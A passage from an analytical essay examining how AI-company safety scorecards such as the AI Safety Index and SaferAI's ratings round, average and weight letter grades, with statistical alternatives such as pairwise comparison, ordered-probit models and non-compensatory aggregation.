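Neither rule is wrong, but the choice affects the institute's conclusions. One of its main findings is that inadequate safety is a global problem, and it points out that the three companies with an F come from the United States, China and Europe. Under the other rule, only Mistral would have an F. The evidence about the companies would be the same, and a D- doesn't indicate adequate safety, but the institute would need a different argument for its finding.

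Rounding down also makes F the widest tier, covering every score from 0 to just under 0.7, while the others are 0.3 or 0.4 points wide. A company at the bottom can therefore improve a lot without getting a better letter, which gives the companies that most need to improve less incentive to do so.

### SaferAI's uneven scale

SaferAI's scale has small steps at the ends (0, 10 and 25%, then 75, 90 and 100%) and 25-point steps in the middle, because Stelling and colleagues thought that distinguishing a bare mention of a practice from no mention required more precision.

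The 10% tier is useful because about six in ten of the 780 scores are either 0 or 10%. Without it, graders would have to give a bare mention either 0 or 25%.

However, people may not be able to recognise a bare mention reliably. Half of the 12 disagreements between Huang and colleagues' assessors were about whether a control deserved a 0 or a 1. A better argument for the small step is that mistakes there do little harm. If two graders disagree about whether a company has mentioned a practice, their scores on SaferAI's scale differ by at most 10 points.

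The small steps at the top of the scale make almost no difference, because only 16 of the 780 scores are 90% or 100%. The only 100% is for how often Anthropic commits to testing its models. Stelling and colleagues' argument about bare mentions also doesn't apply at the top, where graders have to distinguish "mastery of the subject" from "exceptional depth, rigor, and forward-thinking". That seems at least as subjective as any distinction in the middle of the scale.

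The wide steps in the middle are the weakest part of the scale. The boundary between 25% and 50% is blurred, and a single disagreement about it changes a criterion's score by 25 points, which can decide a ranking. For example, Meta scored 21% overall and Google DeepMind 20%. On whether a company has published models of how each risk could lead to harm, Meta got 50% and Google DeepMind 25%. This criterion makes up 4% of the total, so a grader who also gave Google DeepMind 50% would have raised its overall score by one point, tying it with Meta.

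An extra option between 25% and 50% would probably make graders disagree more often, since they would have one more boundary to argue about, but each disagreement would affect the score less. That seems worthwhile for SaferAI, because small errors on 65 criteria may cancel out. It would be less worthwhile for a rubric that publishes each criterion's grade separately.

### Fewer tiers, better descriptions

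The simplest remedy is to use fewer tiers. If Huang and colleagues had merged levels 0 and 1 into "weak" and levels 2 and 3 into "strong", their assessors would have agreed on 25 of the 30 controls (83%) instead of 18, and Cohen's kappa would have risen from 0.41 to 0.63. But a project with no request limit would have got the same score as one with a fixed limit. In each of the five remaining disagreements, one assessor would have given the worst score and the other the best.

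Using fewer tiers doesn't remove the boundary problem. A company has fewer boundaries to be near, but crossing one changes its grade by more. Changing the scale also makes editions harder to compare. In an earlier rating system, described in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI graded companies out of 5 and counted anything above 4 as strong, so readers can't directly compare those grades with its newer percentages.

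Experts could grade on all six tiers, which preserves whatever distinctions they can make, and the organisers could then publish only as many levels as the data support. With a panel of seven experts similar to the psychiatrists, those levels might be "weak", "middling" and "strong".

Better descriptions of the middle tiers would help graders. Alaga and colleagues could replace "core aspects" with a list of the indicators a framework must satisfy to earn a C. They could also remove "appears" and "clearly", ask graders to record their confidence separately, and say which part of the definition takes priority when a company has tried hard but produced a poor framework.

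Worked examples would probably help graders more than new adjectives. Alaga and colleagues' five hypothetical frameworks consist only of grades, with no text explaining why one deserves a C for robustness and another a D. A page of invented policy for each middle tier, with an explanation of its grade, would give experts something concrete to compare with. Borderline cases would be the most useful. Huang and colleagues also suggest more anchors for controls where assessors have to distinguish what a project intends from what it enforces. But their assessors already had a concrete description for every level and still disagreed on 40% of the controls.

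### Publishing the uncertainty

A publisher can print an uncertainty interval beside each grade, however many tiers the rubric has. Alaga and colleagues suggest reporting how much the grades for each criterion vary, which would give readers most of the information they need.

The *AI Safety Index* does not publish the reliability of its scores, so an interval around them has to rest on a guess. The nine overall scores in July 2026 have a standard deviation of 0.85 points. If their reliability were 0.95, which is a generous guess, the standard error would be 0.19 and OpenAI's 95% interval would run from 1.91 to 2.65, which covers C-, C and C+. Google DeepMind's interval would overlap with most of that range. OpenAI's interval would stay entirely below the 2.3 needed for a C+ only if the reliability exceeded 0.9998.

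An interval would show that the fall from 2.31 to 2.28 was probably unimportant. Newspapers could still report only the letter, so the institute should also avoid using arrows to mark changes well within the margin of error.

### Asking which framework is better

Organisers can avoid tiers during grading by showing experts two frameworks at a time and asking which is better on a given criterion. Experts can do this without knowing what a grade of C means. A grader's general severity also matters less, because a harsh grader and a lenient one may prefer the same framework.

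A common method for turning these choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(quality of B − quality of A))

If A and B are equally good, an expert has a 50% chance of choosing A. If A's quality is one unit higher, the chance is 73%. A computer finds the quality scores that best fit all the choices. The experts might split almost evenly on companies as close as Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which would then get nearly equal scores instead of being forced into tiers.

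Comparing companies in pairs takes more work than grading them individually. Nine companies make 36 pairs, so an expert who compared every pair on all seven criteria would make 252 choices instead of giving 63 grades. Organisers can divide the pairs among the experts, as long as enough comparisons connect the companies with one another. Experts who disagree about which dangers matter will still disagree about which framework is better.

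The biggest drawback of comparisons is that they show only relative quality. If all nine frameworks are dangerously weak, one of them still comes first. Alaga and colleagues wanted graders to be able to give the best framework in the industry a poor grade, and the Future of Life Institute also tells its experts to grade against absolute standards. Organisers could partly solve this by adding a few invented frameworks to the comparisons, including one that the experts agreed beforehand was barely acceptable. A company whose framework usually lost to that one would clearly fail, even if it had beaten all its competitors.

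## Can letter grades be turned into numbers and averaged?

Publishers usually combine a company's letter grades into one result by replacing each letter with a number and taking the average. The letters show only the order of the tiers, so the publisher has to decide how far apart the tiers are.

The psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by how much people can change the numbers without losing what they represent. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, keeps equal differences in temperature equal. On an ordinal scale, any renumbering that keeps the order is permissible. The middle item (the median) stays in the middle under every such renumbering, but the order of the averages can change. A conclusion that changes under a permissible renumbering depends on the numbers someone chose and not on the grades.

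Suppose framework X gets a B and a D on two criteria, and framework Y gets two Cs:

| Numbers for B, C and D | X's average | Y's average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2 | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| 4, 3, 1 | 2.5 | 3 | Y leads |
| 4, 2.5, 2 | 3 | 2.5 | X leads |

X leads if the step from C to B is larger than the step from D to C. The letters don't indicate the size of either step, so even the tie depends on assuming the steps are equal.

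Stevens didn't want to ban averaging on ordinal scales, because researchers who did it often got useful results. But he warned that these averages are wrong to the extent that the steps between ranks are unequal.

### Where scorecards assume equal steps

The Future of Life Institute uses the American grade-point scale, on which moving from F to D adds one point, the same as moving from B to A. An expert might reasonably think the first improvement matters far more, because the company has started to take safety seriously. Another might think it hardly matters, because neither an F nor a D company could prevent a catastrophe.

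For the July 2026 index, the choice of numbers affects the ranking less than one might expect. These are the six domain grades that the Future of Life Institute published for each company, sorted from best to worst:

| Company | Domain grades |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+, B, B-, B-, C+, D+ |
| OpenAI | B-, C+, C+, C, C, D+ |
| Google DeepMind | B-, C+, C, C, C-, D |
| Meta | C-, D+, D+, D+, D-, F |
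| Alibaba Cloud | C-, D, D-, D-, F, F |
| Z.ai | C-, D, D-, F, F, F |
| xAI | D, D, D-, F, F, F |
| DeepSeek | D-, D-, F, F, F, F |
| Mistral | D-, F, F, F, F, F |

Each company's best grade is at least as good as the best grade of the company below it, and the same is true of their second-best grades, and so on down to their worst. Averaging the grades will therefore rank the companies in this order whatever numbers replace the letters, as long as better letters get higher numbers and all six domains count equally.

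The institute's own ranking differs only in putting Z.ai ahead of Alibaba Cloud, by 0.01 points, although Alibaba Cloud's letter is better in governance and at least as good in every other domain. The institute presumably averages exact domain scores instead of the rounded letters, in which case Z.ai must score slightly higher in some domains where the two companies have the same letter.

The spacing of the numbers also matters at an earlier step, when the institute averages the experts' grades within each domain. Those grades are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether different numbers would have changed a domain grade.

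Even a secure ranking doesn't justify claims about how much better one company did than another. Anthropic's score of 2.66 is about twice Meta's 1.32. If the institute counted the same grades, from F to A, as 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 4, Anthropic's score would be only about 1.6 times Meta's.

The 2023 review of company policies is more sensitive to the points assigned to each answer. With 2 points for a "yes" and 1 for a "maybe", a company with 34 yeses and one maybe ties with a company with 27 yeses and 15 maybes, and both get a B. The first company would still get a B if a "maybe" were worth half a point (82%) or 1.5 points (83%), but the second would get a C (73%) or an A (91%), respectively.

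A "maybe" should be worth one point if it means an even chance that the company meets the practice. That reading is plausible, since Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues scored how clearly each policy matched each practice. But if a "maybe" means that the company has done part of what the practice requires, its value depends on the practice. For example, half a plan for withdrawing a dangerous model could be almost useless in an emergency.

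SaferAI's uneven percentages don't solve the problem either, because they are based on how precisely graders can tell the tiers apart rather than on how much better one tier is than the next.

In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) calculate a weighted average of scores from 1 to 5, although they write that the scores "do not establish equal intervals". They advise readers to start with the results for each category, and warn against reading anything into small differences in the total before someone has measured how well evaluators agree and tested other weights.

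### How an average can mislead even with equal steps

Averages can also mislead because a scale has a top and a bottom. Suppose experts have finer opinions of companies than the tiers can record. If those opinions are placed on a number line, everything below 0.5 becomes an F, 0.5 to 1.5 becomes a D, 1.5 to 2.5 a C, and so on in equal steps. Opinions of company P average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, while opinions of company Q average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.3.

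The experts think slightly better of Q on average, but if their opinions follow a bell curve, P gets the higher average grade. P gets 63% Fs, 21% Ds, 11% Cs and 5% Bs or As, which average 0.59. Q gets 75% Fs and 25% Ds, which average 0.25. P scores higher because its harshest critics can't offset its admirers' grades by giving it anything lower than an F. This could matter for the *AI Safety Index*, where 18 of the 54 domain grades in July 2026 were Fs.

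Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, call this kind of error an inversion. They also show that researchers who treat ordinal data as measured quantities can find differences that don't exist or miss differences that do. Averaging several ordinal scores doesn't remove these errors, so grading more criteria wouldn't necessarily help. Psychologists almost always treat ordinal data this way. In the three leading journals surveyed, every article that mentioned agree-or-disagree scales and analysed ordinal data treated the answers as ordinary numbers.

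In one of their cases, a t test, a standard method for comparing averages, put one film clearly ahead of another on star ratings, while an ordered-probit model, which estimates the opinions behind the stars, clearly reversed the order. In a similar example from *Ordinal Models*, a set of teaching slides, one film was 0.14 standard deviations better than the other according to the t test and 0.20 worse according to the ordered-probit model. Neither difference was likely to be due to chance, but the example is cherry-picked, according to the slides.

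The ordered-probit model isn't obviously right about the films. In the comments on Kruschke's blog post *Which movie (treatment, group) is better?* (2018), a reader objected that the film the model ranked higher differed from the other mainly in having more one-star ratings and fewer four-star ones. If so, no permissible recoding of the stars would give it the higher average. The model ranked it higher because it estimates, from the wide spread of opinions, that many five-star reviewers would have gone well beyond five stars. Kruschke had already cautioned, in reply to the reader's earlier comments, that the average opinion isn't the only guide to a film's quality, and that the results are hard to interpret because people choose which films to review.

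### When averaging is safe

*Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales* reports that in 2010 the medical education researcher Geoff Norman used real and simulated data to show that tests based on averages are generally more robust than the rank-based tests that critics of averaging recommend. Other experts accept tests based on averages if each group has at least five to ten observations and the data roughly follow a bell curve. AI safety panels may not meet these conditions. The *AI Safety Index* has at most seven grades per company in each domain, and the grades can't follow a bell curve if nearly every expert gives a company an F.

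Norman and Stevens were also largely answering different questions. A robust test rarely finds a difference between averages when there is none, but a real difference might not hold if the tiers were spaced differently. Williams (2021) takes a middle position in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, suggesting that researchers check whether their statistical method's assumptions are plausible instead of simply following Stevens's list of permitted statistics.

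The best evidence on how much the spacing matters comes from economics. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked people in the US and UK to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. The participants then placed the 11 possible answers along a line to show how far apart they had taken them to be. Kaiser and Lepinteur measured how uneven the gaps were:

unevenness = standard deviation of the gaps / largest possible standard deviation

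The result is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale. Among the 883 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average was 0.174, so most people used the scale fairly evenly.

Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced more than 28,000 estimates from 73 published papers on wellbeing. About 25% of the results would change direction under some plausible recoding, and about 60% would if the recoding only had to keep the order. Results with very strong statistical support usually kept their direction. Relative sizes, such as how much worse unemployment is than a loss of income, were much more sensitive to recoding. They found a similar pattern in 16 papers on subjects such as trust and attitudes to risk.

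This suggests that averages are fairly safe for ranking companies that differ clearly, as long as their grades don't cluster at one end of the scale. Suppose one framework gets six Bs and a D, and another gets seven Cs. With equal steps between grades, their averages are 3.71 and 3. The second could lead only if the step from D to C were more than six times as large as the step from C to B. The critics are right about close comparisons, ratios, and companies that divide experts to very different degrees. X and Y tie if the steps are equal, so any difference between those two steps would put one of them ahead.

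AI safety tiers may be less evenly spaced than the points on a scale from 0 to 10, because graders have to interpret descriptions such as "mostly" and "partially". Organisers could check this by asking each expert to place the six tiers of the 2024 rubric on a line, which would take a few minutes.

### Medians and full distributions

Finding the median grade doesn't require converting letters to numbers. If four experts give a framework a B and three give it a D, the median is a B. But if one expert changes a B to a D, the median drops two tiers, while the average on the institute's scale falls by only 0.29. The median also doesn't reflect how bad the low grades are. Four Bs and three Fs still have a median of B, even if the three experts who gave an F have found a fatal flaw.

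With an even number of grades, the median may fall between two tiers. The median of X's B and D could be anywhere between them, and calling it a C would again assume that the steps between grades are equal.

In *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022) recommend comparing all the answers before choosing any summary. They imagine asking 100 Marines and 100 students how often they feel sad. Forty Marines and five students answer "never", but 30 Marines and 20 students answer "always". Both the average and the median suggest that the students are sadder, which hides that more Marines are always sad.

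Organisers could count how many experts gave each AI company at least an A, at least a B, and so on down the scale. If the same number of experts graded two companies and one company's counts are never lower and sometimes higher than the other's, that company has the higher average under every permissible recoding. If each company is ahead at some tiers, the ranking depends on the numerical spacing between grades, and the organisers should report that the grades alone don't determine which company ranks higher. With only a few experts, small differences in the counts could be due to chance. Schnuerch and colleagues provide a free web tool that tests how strongly the data support a consistent ordering.

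The Future of Life Institute could publish these counts without naming the experts. But each domain has at most seven experts, so readers might guess who gave the only A.

### Estimating the distances between tiers

An ordered-probit model estimates the spacing from the grades instead of assuming it. It represents opinions of a company as a bell curve on a continuous line, which a set of thresholds divides into tiers:

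probability of a tier = Φ((upper threshold − average) / SD) − Φ((lower threshold − average) / SD)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The average and standard deviation (SD) can differ between companies, but the thresholds are the same for all of them.

*Ordinal Models* shows how to find the thresholds for a single group, using 1,160 festivalgoers who rated their mood from 1 to 6. Only 0.4% answered 1, and the lowest 0.4% of a standard bell curve lies below −2.63, so that is the first threshold. Another 0.9% answered 2, which puts the second threshold at −2.23. The answer 2 therefore covers 0.40 units of mood. By the same calculation, the answer 5, which 57% of people chose, covers 1.60 units, four times as much.

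These widths are correct only if mood follows a bell curve, so an ordered-probit model replaces the assumption of equal steps with an assumption about how opinions are distributed. Kaiser and Lepinteur note that a recoding can reverse this model's results too. But researchers can check whether the model reproduces the observed grades. It reproduced the grades for Liddell and Kruschke's two films much better than the t test did.

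Software for fitting these models is free, and Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) wrote a tutorial for it, but scorecards may not have enough grades to fit them well. The *AI Safety Index* has 13 tiers, so a model must estimate 12 thresholds from at most 63 grades in each domain. A survey in which 20 experts graded 12 companies on the 2024 rubric would be far more suitable, since it would produce 240 grades per criterion for only five thresholds. The organisers could also include each expert's severity in the model, which would correct for both harsh graders and uneven tiers.

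## What does equal weighting do to an overall grade?

Even if every step between tiers were the same size, an average would depend on how much each criterion counts. Alaga and colleagues think a framework with an F for both credibility and robustness and an A for the other five criteria would deserve no praise. With equal weights, if an A is worth 5 points and an F is worth 0, that framework's seven grades average 25/7, or 3.57, which is closest to a B.

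Averaging the grades within each of the rubric's three categories first, and then across them, gives a different result. Effectiveness gets 0, adherence and assurance get 5 each, and the overall average is 3.33, which is closest to a C. Both calculations use the same grades, and neither has explicit weights.

Both results are too generous because averaging lets a high grade on one criterion make up for a low grade on another. The ratio between two weights determines how much a gain on one criterion offsets a loss on the other. With equal weights, a framework can make up for losing one tier of credibility by gaining one tier of transparency. A framework with a B on both effectiveness criteria and a C on everything else averages 3.29, so it would rank below the one with two Fs.

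Giving effectiveness a larger weight helps less than one might expect. If it had half of the total weight, the framework with two Fs would still score 2.5, halfway between a C and a D. For the score to be closest to an F, effectiveness would need more than 90% of the weight, and the other five criteria would then hardly matter for any company. Making a criterion indispensable, rather than just more important, requires a different way of combining grades.

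Higher scores also offset lower ones in published results. In the scorecard by Stelling and colleagues, xAI scored 5% for risk treatment, which covers safeguards, the lowest of all 12 companies. Its 22% for identifying risks and 21% for analysing them raised its overall score to 16%, level with NVIDIA and ahead of three other companies.

Alaga and colleagues warn that even without an overall grade, readers may intuitively average the separate grades, giving every criterion the same weight. One of their five hypothetical frameworks gets a D for credibility, an E for feasibility and a D for compliance, but its high grades for transparency, empowerment and external scrutiny bring the average up to exactly a C. They therefore suggest that it may be important to develop an official way to combine the seven grades into one.

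### How the number of criteria sets the weights

The 2024 rubric has two criteria for effectiveness, three for adherence and two for assurance. A plain average of all seven gives adherence 43% of the weight and the other two categories 29% each, although nobody has argued that adherence matters 1.5 times as much as effectiveness. If a later version split compliance into two criteria, such as incentives and oversight, adherence would get half the weight. The framework with two Fs would then have its average rise to 3.75 even if its text stayed the same.

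When every category has the same weight, a criterion counts for less if its category contains more criteria. Prabhakar and colleagues' rubric for national AI policies has five categories worth 20% each. Privacy is one of four criteria in the category for people's rights, so it counts for 5% of the total, while enforceability is one of six in the category for effectiveness and feasibility and counts for 3.3%.

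In the *AI Safety Index*, three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing. If the experts gave every indicator within a domain the same weight, whistleblowing would make up 12.5% of the overall grade. A company's strategy for existential safety, one of four indicators in its domain, would make up 4.2%.

The experts' actual weights are undisclosed and may differ from one company to the next. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic. Yet OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also reversed earlier bans on military use, and xAI and Mistral were seeking defence partnerships. Military use may therefore have affected Anthropic's grade for current harms more than the other companies' grades.

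### Equal weights, unequal influence

Two criteria with the same weight can have very different effects on a ranking. Suppose three frameworks get these grades:

| Framework | Credibility | Transparency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E | A | 3.0 |
| 2 | D | C | 2.5 |
| 3 | C | E | 2.0 |

The overall ranking is the exact reverse of the ranking for credibility. Transparency determines the overall order because its grades are four tiers apart, while the grades for credibility are only two tiers apart.

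Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, studied this gap between stated weights and actual influence. They imagine a university dean who averages each staff member's scores for publications, teaching and administration. They measure a criterion's influence by its squared correlation with the overall score, which is the share of variation in overall scores that someone could predict from that criterion alone.

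If the three scores are unrelated but publications have seven times the variance of the other two, publications account for 78% of the variation in the average. Teaching and administration account for 11% each. (Paruolo and colleagues print 1.6%, which must be a slip, because the shares of unrelated criteria add up to 100%.)

Correlation between criteria has a similar effect. Suppose all three scores have the same variance, teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, and publications are uncorrelated with either. The squared correlation with the average is then 0.66 for teaching and for administration, but only 0.23 for publications. By this measure, publications count about a third as much as teaching, although the formula gives them the same weight.

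Averaging the 2024 rubric's grades would probably count some strengths partly twice. One indicator of feasibility is whether the company devotes enough time, money and talent to the framework, and one indicator of empowerment is whether the responsible staff have the resources they need, so a well-funded safety team would raise both grades. A halo effect would add to the correlation between them.

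Paruolo and colleagues found gaps between weight and influence in real rankings. A 2008 university league table gave the teacher-student ratio 20% of the weight, but it had only about 9% of the total influence. In an index of sustainable societies, two of the five components had equal weights, but holding one constant would have removed 67% of the variation in overall scores, compared with 9% for the other. This happened because some components tended to fall when others rose.

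Adjusting the weights often can't make each component's influence match its stated importance. For four of the five indices that Paruolo and colleagues tested, a match would have required some negative weights, which would penalise a country or university for doing well.

The published letters make it possible to run the same check on the July 2026 *AI Safety Index*. The table also includes an older measure, the effective weight, which divides the differences between companies' overall scores among the domains:

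effective weight = covariance of (weight × domain grade) with overall score / variance of overall score

| Domain | Range of grades | Stated weight | Effective weight | Squared correlation with overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | F to B | 16.7% | 19.8% | 0.94 |
| Risk assessment | F to C+ | 16.7% | 18.9% | 0.89 |
| Information sharing | D- to B+ | 16.7% | 18.5% | 0.98 |
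| Safety frameworks | F to B- | 16.7% | 17.5% | 0.92 |
| Current harms | F to B- | 16.7% | 14.6% | 0.67 |
| Existential safety | F to D+ | 16.7% | 10.7% | 0.90 |

Existential safety has the worst results of any domain but the smallest effective weight, because the companies' grades in it are so similar. Six of the nine got an F, and none did better than a D+. These grades lower every company's overall score but do little to separate the companies in the ranking.

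The last column shows how similar the domains are. Information sharing alone predicts 98% of the variation in overall scores, and only current harms ranks the companies very differently. Paruolo and colleagues found the same pattern in the 2009 Human Development Index, which combined life expectancy, literacy, school enrolment and income. The stated weights ranged from 11% to 33%, but the four components had about equal influence because they rose and fell together across countries. Paruolo and colleagues called the weights "little more than cosmetic". The correlations for the *AI Safety Index* are rough because they cover only nine companies, but they suggest most changes to its weights would hardly alter the ranking.

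### Reweighting the July 2026 index

To test this, suppose one domain gets half the total weight and the other five get 10% each:

| Company | Equal weights | Half on existential safety | Half on current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.05 | 2.61 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 1.78 | 2.06 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 1.57 | 1.97 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.41 | 1.09 |
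| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.34 | 1.02 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

These figures come from the rounded-down domain letters, so they are slightly too low. With equal weights, for example, Anthropic gets 2.55 here instead of its official 2.66. The official scores allow a more exact calculation:

new score = 0.6 × official overall score + 0.4 × existential safety score

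A D+ covers scores from 1.3 to just under 1.7, so if existential safety carried half the weight, Anthropic would score between 2.12 and 2.28 and OpenAI between 1.89 and 2.05. Anthropic would drop from a C+ to a C but stay ahead.

The order of the top four companies is hard to change by reweighting the domains, because each company's letter grade in every domain is at least as good as that of the company below it. Anthropic and OpenAI both got a C+ for risk assessment, but the Future of Life Institute says OpenAI leads in that domain, so OpenAI's exact score must be slightly higher. Even so, risk assessment would need more than half of the total weight to put OpenAI first overall.

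The weights matter more lower in the ranking. If current harms counted for half the overall grade, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai would both overtake Meta, because they each got a C- in that domain and Meta got a D-. This reversal holds even after allowing for rounding. Someone who cares mostly about the harm AI is already doing could therefore reasonably put Meta sixth, as in the previous edition.

SaferAI's scorecard is more sensitive to weighting at the top. Stelling and colleagues count its four dimensions equally, which puts Anthropic ahead of OpenAI by 34% to 33%. If risk identification counted twice as much as each of the others, OpenAI would lead by 33.0% to 32.6%. G42's third place depends on its 38% for governance, and it would fall behind Meta if governance counted for less than about 14% of the overall grade.

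### The case for equal weights

Equal weights have a good record in prediction. In 1979, the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared several ways of combining the same information in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. In one example, a university admissions committee's ratings of applicants correlated at only 0.19 with the ratings the students later received from their teachers. An equally weighted combination of test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of each student's previous college correlated at 0.48. The same combination with weights fitted statistically to part of the data correlated at 0.38 on new cases.

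Only 23 of the 111 students had usable committee ratings, so the 0.19 figure is rough. But equal weights did better than human judges in all five comparisons Dawes reports, and better than fitted weights on new cases in three of the four comparisons that include both.

Fitted weights do badly in small samples because they partly reflect chance. Dawes estimates that they need 15 to 20 observations per criterion before they outperform equal weights. Fitted weights for the seven criteria of the 2024 rubric would therefore require 105 to 140 companies with known outcomes, but SaferAI found only 12 companies with a published framework.

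Imperfect weights also do less damage than people tend to expect. If two criteria are unrelated, and one formula counts the first double while another counts the second double, the two sets of scores still have a correlation of 0.80. *Robustness of equal weights* (Cook, 2013) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's later summary of this research, that equal weights are likely to predict new cases as accurately as the weights that best fitted the original ones.

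Equal weights can also help when people disagree about what matters. Dawes describes a dispute in Denver in 1974 over which bullets the police should use. Two researchers identified three considerations: whether a bullet would stop an attacker, how likely it was to cause serious injury, and how likely it was to harm bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers suggested equal ones and had ballistics experts rate the bullets. The city adopted a bullet that was better than the existing one at stopping attackers and less likely to injure people.

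The three criteria had equal weights, but the ratings for serious injury and harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so in effect avoiding injury counted for two thirds and stopping an attacker for one third. The new bullet beat the old one on both, so it would have scored higher under any weights. The weights mattered only for choosing among the eight bullets that no other bullet beat on both.

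Equal weights are also hard to manipulate. Prabhakar and colleagues call them a "transparent baseline" that stops evaluators from adjusting the weights after seeing who benefits. They allow other weights if evaluators declare and justify them before scoring and also report the equally weighted result. This rule is sensible for AI safety scorecards, since a small change in SaferAI's weights would be enough to determine whether Anthropic or OpenAI ranks higher. The rule doesn't remove all discretion, because whoever divides a subject into categories also influences the weights.

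### Does the defence apply to safety frameworks?

Dawes could check the predictions against outcomes, such as students' later grades, which isn't yet possible for safety frameworks. He didn't think a lack of outcome data ruled out equal weights, and gave the example of admitting students according to how fulfilled they will be in their careers decades later, which nobody can measure in time. But he had no data for such cases, so his argument depends on whether the conditions that made equal weights work elsewhere also hold there.

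The first condition is that experts have chosen relevant criteria and know which direction is better on each one. Dawes found that people are good at this but much worse at combining the information. The 2024 rubric largely satisfies the condition, although its list of criteria is probably incomplete.

The criteria must also be on comparable scales. Dawes first standardised them, giving each the same average and spread, and he called it "nonsensical" to weight incomparable measures equally without this step. AI safety scorecards use the same letters for every criterion but don't equalise the spread, which is why existential safety has so little effect on the index's ranking. Standardising would fix that, but it would also grade each company relative to the others. If every company did badly in a domain, that would no longer lower anyone's score, which would defeat the purpose of the institute's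 absolute standards.

Equal weights also work best when the criteria aren't negatively correlated. The six domains of the *AI Safety Index* are all positively correlated with one another. Credibility and feasibility may not be, because the commitments most likely to keep risks acceptable may also be the hardest to meet. In the five hypothetical frameworks of Alaga and colleagues, the correlation between the two grades is −0.87. These grades are invented, so they aren't evidence about real companies, but they show that the rubric's designers could imagine such a conflict.

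The most serious problem with equal weighting is that the value of one criterion can depend on another. If a framework's safeguards don't work, the company gains little safety by following it faithfully. Suppose safety equals effectiveness multiplied by adherence, each measured from 0 to 1, and companies are spread evenly across both scales with no correlation between the two. A plain average of the two scores would still correlate at 0.93 with safety, which is excellent by the standards of Dawes's studies. But a company with 0 for effectiveness and 1 for adherence would average 0.5, even though its true safety is 0. Equal weights can therefore rank most companies well and still badly misjudge a framework like the one with two Fs.

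Dawes was also defending rankings. When critics objected that correlations ignore the harm of admitting a weak student, he replied that most social decisions involve choosing the best of the available options. This supports using an equally weighted score to rank Anthropic above Meta, but not to give Anthropic a C+, because that grade is a judgement about how good its practices are, and it changes with the weights. If each of the six domains in turn gets half the weight, the published letter grades give Anthropic overall scores from 2.05 (a C) to 2.85 (a B-). The institute could print that range beside the overall grade without any more work from its experts.

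## What are the alternatives to an equally weighted total?

Scorecard publishers have at least five other options. They can leave out the total, ask experts for weights, multiply scores instead of adding them, require a minimum grade on essential criteria, or score companies by their worst results.

The usual guide to such choices is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. According to it, designers should start from a theory of what they are measuring, choose whichever weights and formula fit that theory, and then test how much the results depend on those choices. The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* adds that designers have to decide whether a high score on one indicator may make up for a low score on another.

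### A profile with no total

Alaga and colleagues recommend publishing the seven grades without a total. This avoids having to choose weights or turn letters into numbers, but it assumes that readers will look at all seven grades and know which ones matter.

Readers can still use profiles to rank two frameworks if one is at least as good as the other on every criterion. The top four companies in the July 2026 *AI Safety Index* meet this condition on their published letter grades, so readers could put them in order without a total. Often, however, each framework is better on some criterion. Alaga and colleagues' five hypothetical frameworks form ten pairs, and readers can rank only four of those pairs from the grades alone. Framework 4 has lower grades than Framework 5 on six criteria, including Fs for credibility and transparency, but it has a D for feasibility where Framework 5 has an E.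 Few readers would hesitate to prefer Framework 5, but because of that one grade, this method can't rank the two.

The OECD handbook quotes a description of two camps. "Aggregators" think a single figure can capture something real and is very useful for getting the attention of the media and policymakers. "Non-aggregators" would stop at a good set of indicators, because they consider any weighting arbitrary. A practical reason to publish a total for AI companies is that, without one, a journalist will probably make one up or a company will advertise its best grade. But a total can hide a serious failing, so a publisher that prints one should print the profile next to it.

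### Weights from experts

One way to set weights is budget allocation, in which each expert divides 100 points among the criteria. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes how this was done for an index that ranks 135 countries on how they govern AI. For the first edition, the index's core team gave 80 points to government policies and actions and 20 to groups outside government. The second edition is structured differently, so the team adapted the weights to 60% for AI policy, 30% for enabling conditions such as the rule of law, and 10% for civil society.

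Anyone can inspect such weights and argue with them, but their meaning isn't always clear. The team considered data quality as well as relevance, so civil society got a low weight partly because its data are harder to compare between countries. If organisers weighted the 2024 rubric in the same way, compliance might count for little just because outsiders can't see much of it.

Experts may also not realise what their weights imply. Someone who gives 30 points to credibility and 10 to transparency has accepted that three extra tiers of transparency make up for one lost tier of credibility. Organisers could ask experts directly whether they accept that trade. An expert who rejects it either needs different weights or doesn't want an average at all. The latter matters most for safety frameworks, because better weights don't stop high grades from offsetting low ones.

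### Multiplying instead of adding

In a footnote, Alaga and colleagues suggest a possible formula for an overall grade:

overall score = (weight 1 × Effectiveness) × (weight 2 × Adherence) × (weight 3 × Assurance)

They want to give some categories more weight and to discourage low scores in all of them. Multiplication achieves the second aim, but these weights can't achieve the first. The same formula can be written as:

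overall score = (weight 1 × weight 2 × weight 3) × (Effectiveness × Adherence × Assurance)

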